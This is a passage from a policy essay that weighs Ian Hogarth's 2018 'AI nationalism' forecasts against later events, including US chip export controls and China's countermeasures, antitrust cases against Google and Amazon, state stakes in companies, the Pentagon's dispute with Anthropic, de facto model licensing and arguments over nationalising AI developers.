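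The AI diffusion rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, but it would also have let the US government decide how much AI computing power many friendly governments could have. American companies and several of those governments objected, and on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, BIS said it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration wanted allies to buy more American AI, and it was arranging large chip sales to Gulf states that week. It still used export law to control some models, making the American developer Anthropic withdraw two of its models in June 2026.

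### Selling to China after all

American policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, which stopped sales. In July it reversed the decision, and in August it approved the H20 and a similar chip from AMD on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. This arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licences.

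In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip at the time, again in return for a share of the proceeds (Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026)). The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

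The conditions are strict on paper. For each chip, a seller can ship China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and it must show that the sales will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also check each shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. The government can then charge a 25% import tariff, which is easier to defend in court than a payment for a licence.

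Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, remained restricted. But the change undid much of the export control work of 2022 and 2023, when BIS was debating limits on far less powerful chips.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

For years, Chinese companies could legally rent access to advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's best chips and let developers in China train models on them.

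BIS closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI had some 200,000 chips of the same generation in one American system by mid-2025. The limit also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. It counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

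Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS thinks smugglers are unusually likely to use Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so it now requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies operating there. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

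According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a company with deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. By the end of 2026, a Chinese company could buy H200s for use in China with a licence, under American rules meant to encourage applications, but BIS was making it much harder for the same company to rent them in Singapore.

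### China's replies

China controls some materials almost as completely as the United States and its allies control advanced chips. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after BIS announced the memory controls.

Rare earths gave China far more leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume issuing licences for magnets. American officials had previously refused to trade security controls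 for commercial concessions, and some criticised the bargain.

A bigger round of restrictions began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This would have closed a gap that subsidiaries had used for years. Ten days later China announced that certain foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Chinese officials would decide case by case on supplies for advanced chips, chipmaking machines and AI with potential military uses.

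China had copied the foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed that each side would suspend its new measure for a year. The American suspension ran to 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). China had shown that it could make the United States suspend an export control, which its protests and lawsuits had not achieved.

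China has also used competition law. When it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers and to let them buy a year's supply of its chips. American law later forbade many of those sales. In September 2025 China's market regulator said Nvidia had broken the terms.

China then started turning down chips that the United States was willing to let it buy. Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 soon after the United States approved its sale, and told companies not to buy another chip that Nvidia had designed for them. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter before the ban took full effect. The Chinese government has since encouraged companies to avoid American chips, including the H200, "unless absolutely necessary",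 according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

### Limits on American investment in China

Outbound investment rules, which limit what a country's own investors may fund abroad, are the closest match to the blocked partnerships that Hogarth expected. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, using the emergency economic powers that Hogarth had mentioned.

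The Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025 and covers purchases of shares, some loans, new subsidiaries and joint ventures. Investors do not apply for a licence, but they must find out for themselves what a Chinese company does, and then either stay out or report the deal within 30 days of completing it. The rule bans investment in AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. For other AI, the restrictions depend mainly on how much computing a developer used to train its model. The rule bans investment above 10²⁵ operations and requires investors to report it between 10²³ and 10²⁵.

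These limits are fairly generous. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so on that test an American fund could have bought a stake in the company as long as it told the Treasury. Benchmark went ahead with its investment in Manus in 2025, reportedly because its lawyers concluded that Manus built its agent on other companies' models and so did not count as a developer.

Congress put the system into law that December with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. It added supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, and Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the countries. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new regulations. Repealing the Act would take another vote in Congress, whereas a president could have cancelled Biden's order without one.

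These rules still mostly do not cover ordinary contracts between American and Chinese AI companies. In 2025, for example, Apple agreed to use Alibaba's models on iPhones in China. American officials and members of Congress questioned the deal, but the investment rule did not forbid it because Apple was buying a service rather than investing in Alibaba.

### Do the controls work?

The evidence is clearest for chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. It also estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were legally sold or smuggled to China. Feith (2026), a former national security official, told a Senate committee that the controls were working, and said Nvidia's leading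 chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Huawei's newest chip still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

These estimates come from supporters of controls. CSIS reports that the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That forecast can be consistent with the estimates, because half of a market that is short of chips may be a small amount. The rising share shows that Chinese suppliers are replacing Nvidia in China, but not that China has as much computing power as it wants.

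The effect on models is much smaller. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China researcher Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. The research group Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of seven months since 2023. These lags are much shorter than might be expected for a country with a small fraction of the computing power. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap by using more efficient methods, renting chips abroad and training on the answers of American models. They also kept the chips they had bought before each rule took effect. Developers use a generation of chips for frontier training for about four years, so the 2022 and 2023 rules may only now be having their full effect.

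Chan points to money as another constraint besides chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China would probably trail in computing power even if it could buy any chips it wanted. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

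Smuggling has weakened the controls, though nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* found that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. Because the amount of smuggling is so uncertain, so is any estimate of China's computing power, including the Institute for Progress's figure of 21 to 49 times, which excludes smuggled chips.

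The cost to Nvidia is easier to measure. The company wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 ban and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that October that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Yet its worldwide sales rose by more than half that year because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply, so it is very unlikely to have lacked money for research.

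### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they will keep using its software and paying for its research, and Huawei will have fewer customers to learn from. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that fixed technical limits soon go out of date. It discusses a limit that rises as the best chips improve, so that American companies can keep selling in China, but not their newest technology. The H200 rule moves some way towards this.

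Supporters of the controls reply that China will build its own industry whatever the United States does. In 2014, four years before the first of these controls, China set a goal of leading the world in chips by 2030. As long as Chinese factories can't meet demand, supporters argue, each American chip sold there adds to China's computing power instead of replacing a Chinese chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that unlimited sales of H200s could cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least 21 times to less than seven times, and possibly to near parity.

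Making H200s for China could also reduce the supply of chips at home. The Institute for Progress later estimated that, if the supply of memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful Blackwell chips for other customers. This is a worst case, since memory makers can expand production.

China's behaviour since August 2025 supports each side on a different point. Its government discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 even when they were legal, so supporters seem right that it wants independence from American chips almost regardless of what it must give up. But that also means controls are unlikely to make China dependent again, and Nvidia may never recover the market. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies mostly preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and ignored official encouragement to switch, but the controls gave them a reason to take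 it seriously.

The critics' case would be stronger if Huawei could make enough chips to meet demand. Until it can, refusing to sell chips to China probably does slow Chinese developers. The value of the time gained depends on how much the next few years matter in AI. A lead of several months would bring little benefit if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, but it could matter enormously if AI is about to start improving itself.

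### Verdict on partnerships, Taiwan and Korea

Hogarth was partly right about partnerships. In October 2019, well within the few years he allowed, BIS put several of China's best-known AI companies on the Entity List, including SenseTime, which he had used as an example of a state-backed champion. This cut them off from many American suppliers. But the official reason was their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, not the motive he described. The limit on American investment fits his reasoning best, but it came in August 2023, slightly late even on a generous reading. Neither measure has stopped ordinary commercial deals between American and Chinese AI companies.

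Hogarth did not forecast export controls, but they support his account of why states would act. BIS justified its 2022 rule by citing the danger that AI would strengthen China's military, and governments on both sides have accepted large losses for their own companies to hold back a rival. Hogarth underestimated how far states would go. He expected them to protect their champions, but the United States has deliberately cost its most valuable champion tens of billions of dollars in sales.

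Hogarth's claim that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more fraught was right about chips but only partly right overall. The US government now decides which Chinese customers TSMC may serve. From the end of 2025, it also ended the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China, and it reportedly replaced that permission with annual licences. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers now have to satisfy both the US government, which controls their access to equipment, and the Chinese government, which controls their access to materials.

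The wider tension has causes other than chips. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry. China held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first broad chip rule, because a senior American politician had visited. The main danger on the Korean peninsula is still North Korea's nuclear weapons. Although chips are not the reason a war over Taiwan might start, they have raised its stakes, as Hogarth expected.

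## How governments treated their own AI companies

Export controls aimed at China hurt Nvidia as a side effect, but governments have also acted directly on their own AI companies, as prosecutors, customers, shareholders and regulators. Hogarth predicted that the United States would bring no antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would want their help against China. He also thought states might nationalise important AI companies.

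### Antitrust

The antitrust prediction held for 28 months. In October 2020, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for monopolising internet search. Three more federal cases against the two companies followed, under presidents of both parties.

| Case | Who sued, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Justice Department and 11 states, October 2020 | Judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024 and ordered changes in September 2025; both sides have appealed |
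| Google, advertising tools | Justice Department and eight states, January 2023 | Judge found that Google broke the law in April 2025 and ordered changes in September 2026; Google is appealing |
| Amazon, online retail | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states, September 2023 | Trial set for March 2027 |
| Amazon, advertising | FTC and 22 states, August 2026 | At an early stage |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had protected its monopoly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The government asked Mehta to ban the payments, to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to leave open the possibility of a later sale of its Android phone software. He refused all three requests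 in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Instead, he banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

AI played a large part in Mehta's reasoning. No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was handling 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million. Mehta thought AI companies were already better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been for decades, so he was wary of handicapping Google. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, to prevent Google from doing in AI what it had done in search.

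Mehta wrote about competition between companies and did not mention rivalry with China when he explained why Google could keep Chrome and go on paying Apple. He listed the Chinese developer DeepSeek as one of several new competitors, along with Elon Musk's Grok.

Google used Hogarth's argument. In *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership*, the company warned that the government's proposals would hold back American innovation during a "global race with China". CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, added that restrictions on Google's AI business would help foreign competitors and endanger national security. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and other executives made a similar case to the new Trump administration, according to the ABA Journal. Critics replied that the companies were exaggerating the Chinese threat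 to escape antitrust law.

Trump had already shown some sympathy for the argument. As a candidate in October 2024, he said that China was afraid of Google and that breaking up the company would be dangerous. But in March 2025 his Justice Department again asked for the sale of Chrome, though it dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, because it feared unintended effects on a fast-changing industry. In July 2026 government lawyers were still asking an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The government and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

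The advertising case ended much the same way. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its software for selling advertising space to get access to its advertising exchange. The government wanted her to break up the business, which brought in $30 billion in 2025, about 8% of Alphabet's revenue. Brinkema called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, and ordered Google to make its tools work with competing products and tell publishers more about its auctions. She, too, cited AI, which she thought might disrupt the industry before a breakup could be completed.

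Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted this as the government's third failed attempt out of three to break up a large technology company. The FTC had lost its case against Meta in November 2025, when a judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly in social networking, largely because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. In his notes for the Senate in 2018, Zuckerberg had argued that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In the FTC case, a Chinese company helped Meta show that it had competition, because Meta's users were spending so much time on TikTok.

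Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, complains that the judges found that Google had broken the law but left it with the means to do so again. His criticism of the remedies may be fair, but the judges' restraint owed much to older legal doctrine, which requires strong proof that illegal conduct created a monopoly before a court breaks up a company.

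Amazon has not yet faced trial over its alleged monopoly. The FTC accuses it of keeping prices high across the internet by punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives a trial date of 29 March 2027, three and a half years after the FTC sued. Sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have got worse in the meantime, according to *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026).

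The newer case is mainly about deception. The FTC and the states allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon (2026) replied that the average price of a click on its search advertisements stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while more of those clicks led to sales. This is an ordinary commercial defence that does not rely on competition with China over AI.

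China was harder on its own champions during the same period. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, from going ahead with what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Both governments were therefore acting against their champions at a time when Hogarth would have expected them to protect those companies from domestic opponents. The Chinese government later became friendlier, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping met technology executives in Beijing, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

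### The state as a customer

SenseTime, Hogarth's example of a champion with the state as a key customer, shows the danger of relying on government orders. Its business with cities fell from almost half its revenue in 2021 to less than a tenth in 2023, after local governments cut their spending.

The US government was buying little from American AI companies when Hogarth wrote in 2018, and Google was giving up its Pentagon contract. Purchases have since grown. In February 2025 Google withdrew a promise not to develop AI for weapons, and that July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

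These sums are small for the companies. Even if the Pentagon spent every dollar, the four contracts would total 2% of the $40 billion that OpenAI announced it was raising that spring. A defence ministry that buys fighter aircraft is often its supplier's main customer, so it can set terms. The Pentagon had much less commercial influence over AI developers, so when it wanted to change Anthropic's terms, it had to use legal powers instead.

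### The state as a shareholder

In 2018 Hogarth had heard only "talk" of the Chinese government taking special management shares, small stakes that give the state far more influence over a company than their size suggests. The talk was accurate. In 2020 an investment vehicle linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of the main operating company of Weibo, a social network. In 2021 a similar vehicle reportedly paid about 2 million yuan (some $300,000) for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2023 state investors took 1% of subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent.

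The state could appoint one of the three directors of ByteDance's subsidiary. Its Weibo stake carried a similar right and a veto over certain content decisions. The state holds its stakes in subsidiaries because these have the Chinese licences the business needs, while foreign investors usually own shares in a parent company registered elsewhere. ByteDance says the arrangement covers only its services in China.

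The known shares are mostly in businesses that carry news, video and social media, where the state mainly cares about what people see. These businesses use machine learning to select much of that material, so the shares give officials some influence over AI. But China began experimenting with such shares at state-owned media companies years before Hogarth's essay, and they look more like a tool of censorship than part of a race with the United States.

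The American government became a shareholder on a larger scale. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, the only American company that both designs and makes advanced processors. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million new shares, at $20.47 each, when the stock was trading at nearly $25. The money came from subsidies for chip factories that Congress had approved in 2022, including $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion promised for a secure military supply of chips.

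Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something in return for the subsidies. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over investments in China, but changed his mind after meeting him.

The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, so the option discourages Intel from selling them. In China, a stake a tenth the size of the government's stake in Intel comes with a board seat. Trump obtained more control in the steel industry. When he allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025, he secured a golden share with vetoes over moving the headquarters, closing certain plants and sending jobs abroad.

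Intel warned investors that the government's stake might hurt its sales abroad and make it harder to win grants from other governments. Critics also worried that chip designers would feel political pressure to use Intel's factories. The government had a direct financial interest in one American chipmaker while it was writing the export rules for all of them. The investment is a good example of AI nationalism as Hogarth defined it, because officials used public money to try to keep advanced chip production in the country. It counts as direct investment in his list, a less drastic step than nationalisation.

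### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was one of the four developers with a Pentagon contract in 2025. It had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and the "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives these dates, following the court's account.

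Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Officials had reportedly threatened to declare Anthropic a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei said these threats contradicted each other, because the government would be calling Claude both dangerous and indispensable. OpenAI agreed its own terms with the Pentagon within days.

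On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in military systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his chief information officer ordered the department to stop using the products of Anthropic, one of the strongest American AI developers, and to remove them within 180 days. Hegseth relied in part on a 2018 procurement law, passed when Congress was mainly worried about foreign suppliers such as Huawei and the Russian security company Kaspersky.

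Pentagon officials argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models was itself a risk. Unlike an arms manufacturer, an AI developer that objects to a war can change how its product behaves after delivery by updating the model. Anthropic's limits on use heightened the concern, since officials could imagine the company enforcing them during an operation.

Courts disagreed about whether Hegseth had acted lawfully. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to a November account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to its systems,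 whether the department or its contractors used the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said that other American businesses could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government decisions in three major cases since 2018.

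Hogarth predicted the outline of this conflict. When Google gave up its contract in 2018, the Pentagon simply lost a supplier, but eight years later it tried to penalize refusal.

### Licences by another name

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the order tells national security agencies to build a secret test of how well a model can hack computer systems. A developer can then ask whether its unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

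Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. It was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on hacking and biology and which Anthropic offered only to selected users. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models.

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute in New York, described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a ban of this kind also covers foreigners in the country. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access to the models too.

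Officials said they were worried about security. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block an unsafe release but objected to how the administration had done it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after the release and without clear criteria. Transformer also raised the suspicion that the administration was less worried about Fable than angry with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract.

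The next case made retaliation a less convincing explanation. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded that officials had not singled Anthropic out. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and received similar treatment, though it was able to negotiate before launch instead of having to pull a product afterwards. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that OpenAI's managers said they did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" but thought cooperation was the best way to wider access.

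Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July after a nineteen-day absence. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, concluded that the United States now licenses models in practice. This is one of the few points on which the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, agrees with the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation's writer predicted this when Trump signed the order and, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), took the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6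 as confirmation.

A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if refusing to take part is risky enough. A developer that releases a model without asking may have to withdraw it days later, after customers have started to build products on it. Asking first delays the release by up to 30 days. CFIUS reviews create a similar incentive, but a company that files with CFIUS gets lasting protection in return. Nobody outside the administration and the participating companies knows whether the AI framework offers similar protection.

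Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not have set up compulsory licensing without a law from Congress or some existing authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably true of a general licensing scheme, but the Commerce Department avoided the problem by applying an existing export law to particular models. In June neither company sued the government before making a deal, perhaps because a lawsuit would have outlasted the restriction.

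Supporters of stricter oversight, such as the NYU Stern centre, see some value in the order. The centre thinks a government test for dangerous hacking ability is a better foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries more that an administration could demand a safety test in return for approval one year and politically convenient answers the next. China already requires approval for AI services open to the public and decides what content they may produce.

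The withdrawal is hard to explain as simply protecting a national champion, because it kept foreign customers from using an American product. RANE says this could help Chinese developers sell theirs. Officials treated the model more like a weapon whose spread they needed to control, even if that hurt its maker. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of such interventions in individual companies, though the president still says he opposes AI regulation. In December the government also asked two developers to pause research on cryptography.

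### Has any state nationalised an AI developer?

By December 2026 no government had nationalised a leading AI developer. Several states own important laboratories, most of which they built themselves. Abu Dhabi's government, for instance, funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released the Falcon models in 2023. The Russian state owns just over half of Sberbank, a bank that develops AI models, but it was the majority owner long before modern AI existed.

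Yandex, Russia's leading search and AI company, came closer to nationalization. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors for about $5 billion in 2024, after the war in Ukraine made the parent's position untenable. The Russian government had to approve the sale and required a discount of at least half from market value. The state therefore decided who could own the company and roughly what they paid, but did not become the owner.

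The arguments for nationalisation are mostly about what AI might become. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could keep the plans for superhuman AI safe from Chinese spies, and that a private company should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A single project could also end the race between American laboratories, which gives each a reason to cut corners on safety.

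The Pentagon dispute brought out a simpler democratic argument. If a technology decides wars, voters may want elected officials, not a company's chief executive, to set the limits on its use. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, so "any lawful use" would permit things that voters never approved. The two sides disagree about which institution is more trustworthy, and people who dislike the current president tend to see this differently from people who like him.

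Cost is an obvious objection to nationalization, because the American constitution requires the government to pay owners a fair price for what it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in early 2025, nearly six times what Congress had set aside for the whole chip industry in 2022. A president would also need permission from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills without it during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

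The government would then own the computers and the models, but the researchers could resign. It might also slow the work by replacing several competing laboratories with one bureaucracy. Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, makes a more serious objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). She worries that a single project would give too much power to the few people who ran it, and doubts that it would necessarily be more secure or less likely to provoke China. Competing companies can at least expose one another's mistakes.

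Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the American government could control AI laboratories without owning them, through a growing set of rules, contracts and security requirements. As a precedent, President Wilson took over the running of the railways in December 1917, and the government operated them for 26 months without buying them. Events in 2026 mostly support Cheng and Katzke's argument. Within four months, the US government shut one developer out of military work, took two models off the market and decided who could use a third. It did this without paying for the power or taking on any of the companies' large chip bills.

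But everything on that list is a way of stopping a company. When the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do something, the company refused, and the government could only punish it and turn to a competitor. An owner could have replaced the chief executive. Orders are also less secure than ownership because a judge can overturn them, as the California court did with one of the designations. Ownership would therefore still give a government the power to decide what a laboratory builds, which it now lacks. That power matters little while several good developers are competing for the government's business, but it would matter much more if one developer moved far ahead of the others and refused a government request.

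### Verdict on antitrust and nationalisation

Hogarth was wrong about antitrust. The Justice Department sued Google little more than two years after the essay, and the FTC sued Amazon three years after that. He made his forecast only "for now", which might not cover the Amazon suit, filed just after even a generous count of the next few years, but does cover the Google suit. The argument about China, which was his reason, did not stop American officials from suing, though they had heard it from the companies and from Trump himself. Google has not been broken up because judges were cautious, partly because of AI, but an appeal could still change that. Amazon's monopoly case has not yet come to trial.

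He was also wrong about nationalisation, as no government had taken over a leading developer by the middle of 2023 or by the end of 2026. Governments did take more control, however. The Chinese share scheme he mentioned spread from 2020, and the American government bought a stake in Intel in 2025 and in 2026 began to decide who could use new models. These measures fit his view that states would not leave such a technology entirely to companies, but so far governments have got much of what they want without nationalising the developers.

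## Public money and sovereign AI: whether smaller states can compete

A government can only regulate, fund or take over a leading AI developer if its country has one, and most countries don't. Hogarth thought in 2018 that smaller states could change this, because the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading companies spent on compute was small compared with a government's budget. In theory, Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could compete "head to head" with the United States and China. He also thought that once states realised what was at stake, their spending could raise AI investment to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level.

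The second claim undermines the first, because if spending rises a hundredfold, a bill of hundreds of millions becomes tens of billions, which far fewer governments can pay.

### What it costs to compete

A middle-sized government could probably still pay for the most expensive training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the record cost up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. The true record may be higher, because Poleg's chart covers only some models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the record would now be more than sixty times GPT-4's cost.

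But Hogarth was comparing government budgets with everything the leading companies spent on compute, and final training runs are a small part of that. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and basic research. A country that follows the leaders can skip many of their failed experiments and copy their results for a fraction of the price. It will be behind the leaders rather than competing directly with them, though that may be good enough for many purposes.

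Hogarth's figure stayed roughly right for longer than might be expected. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, about 90 times its 2023 rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Matching that would take about 8% of Germany's federal budget, or about half of what Singapore's government spent in 2025.

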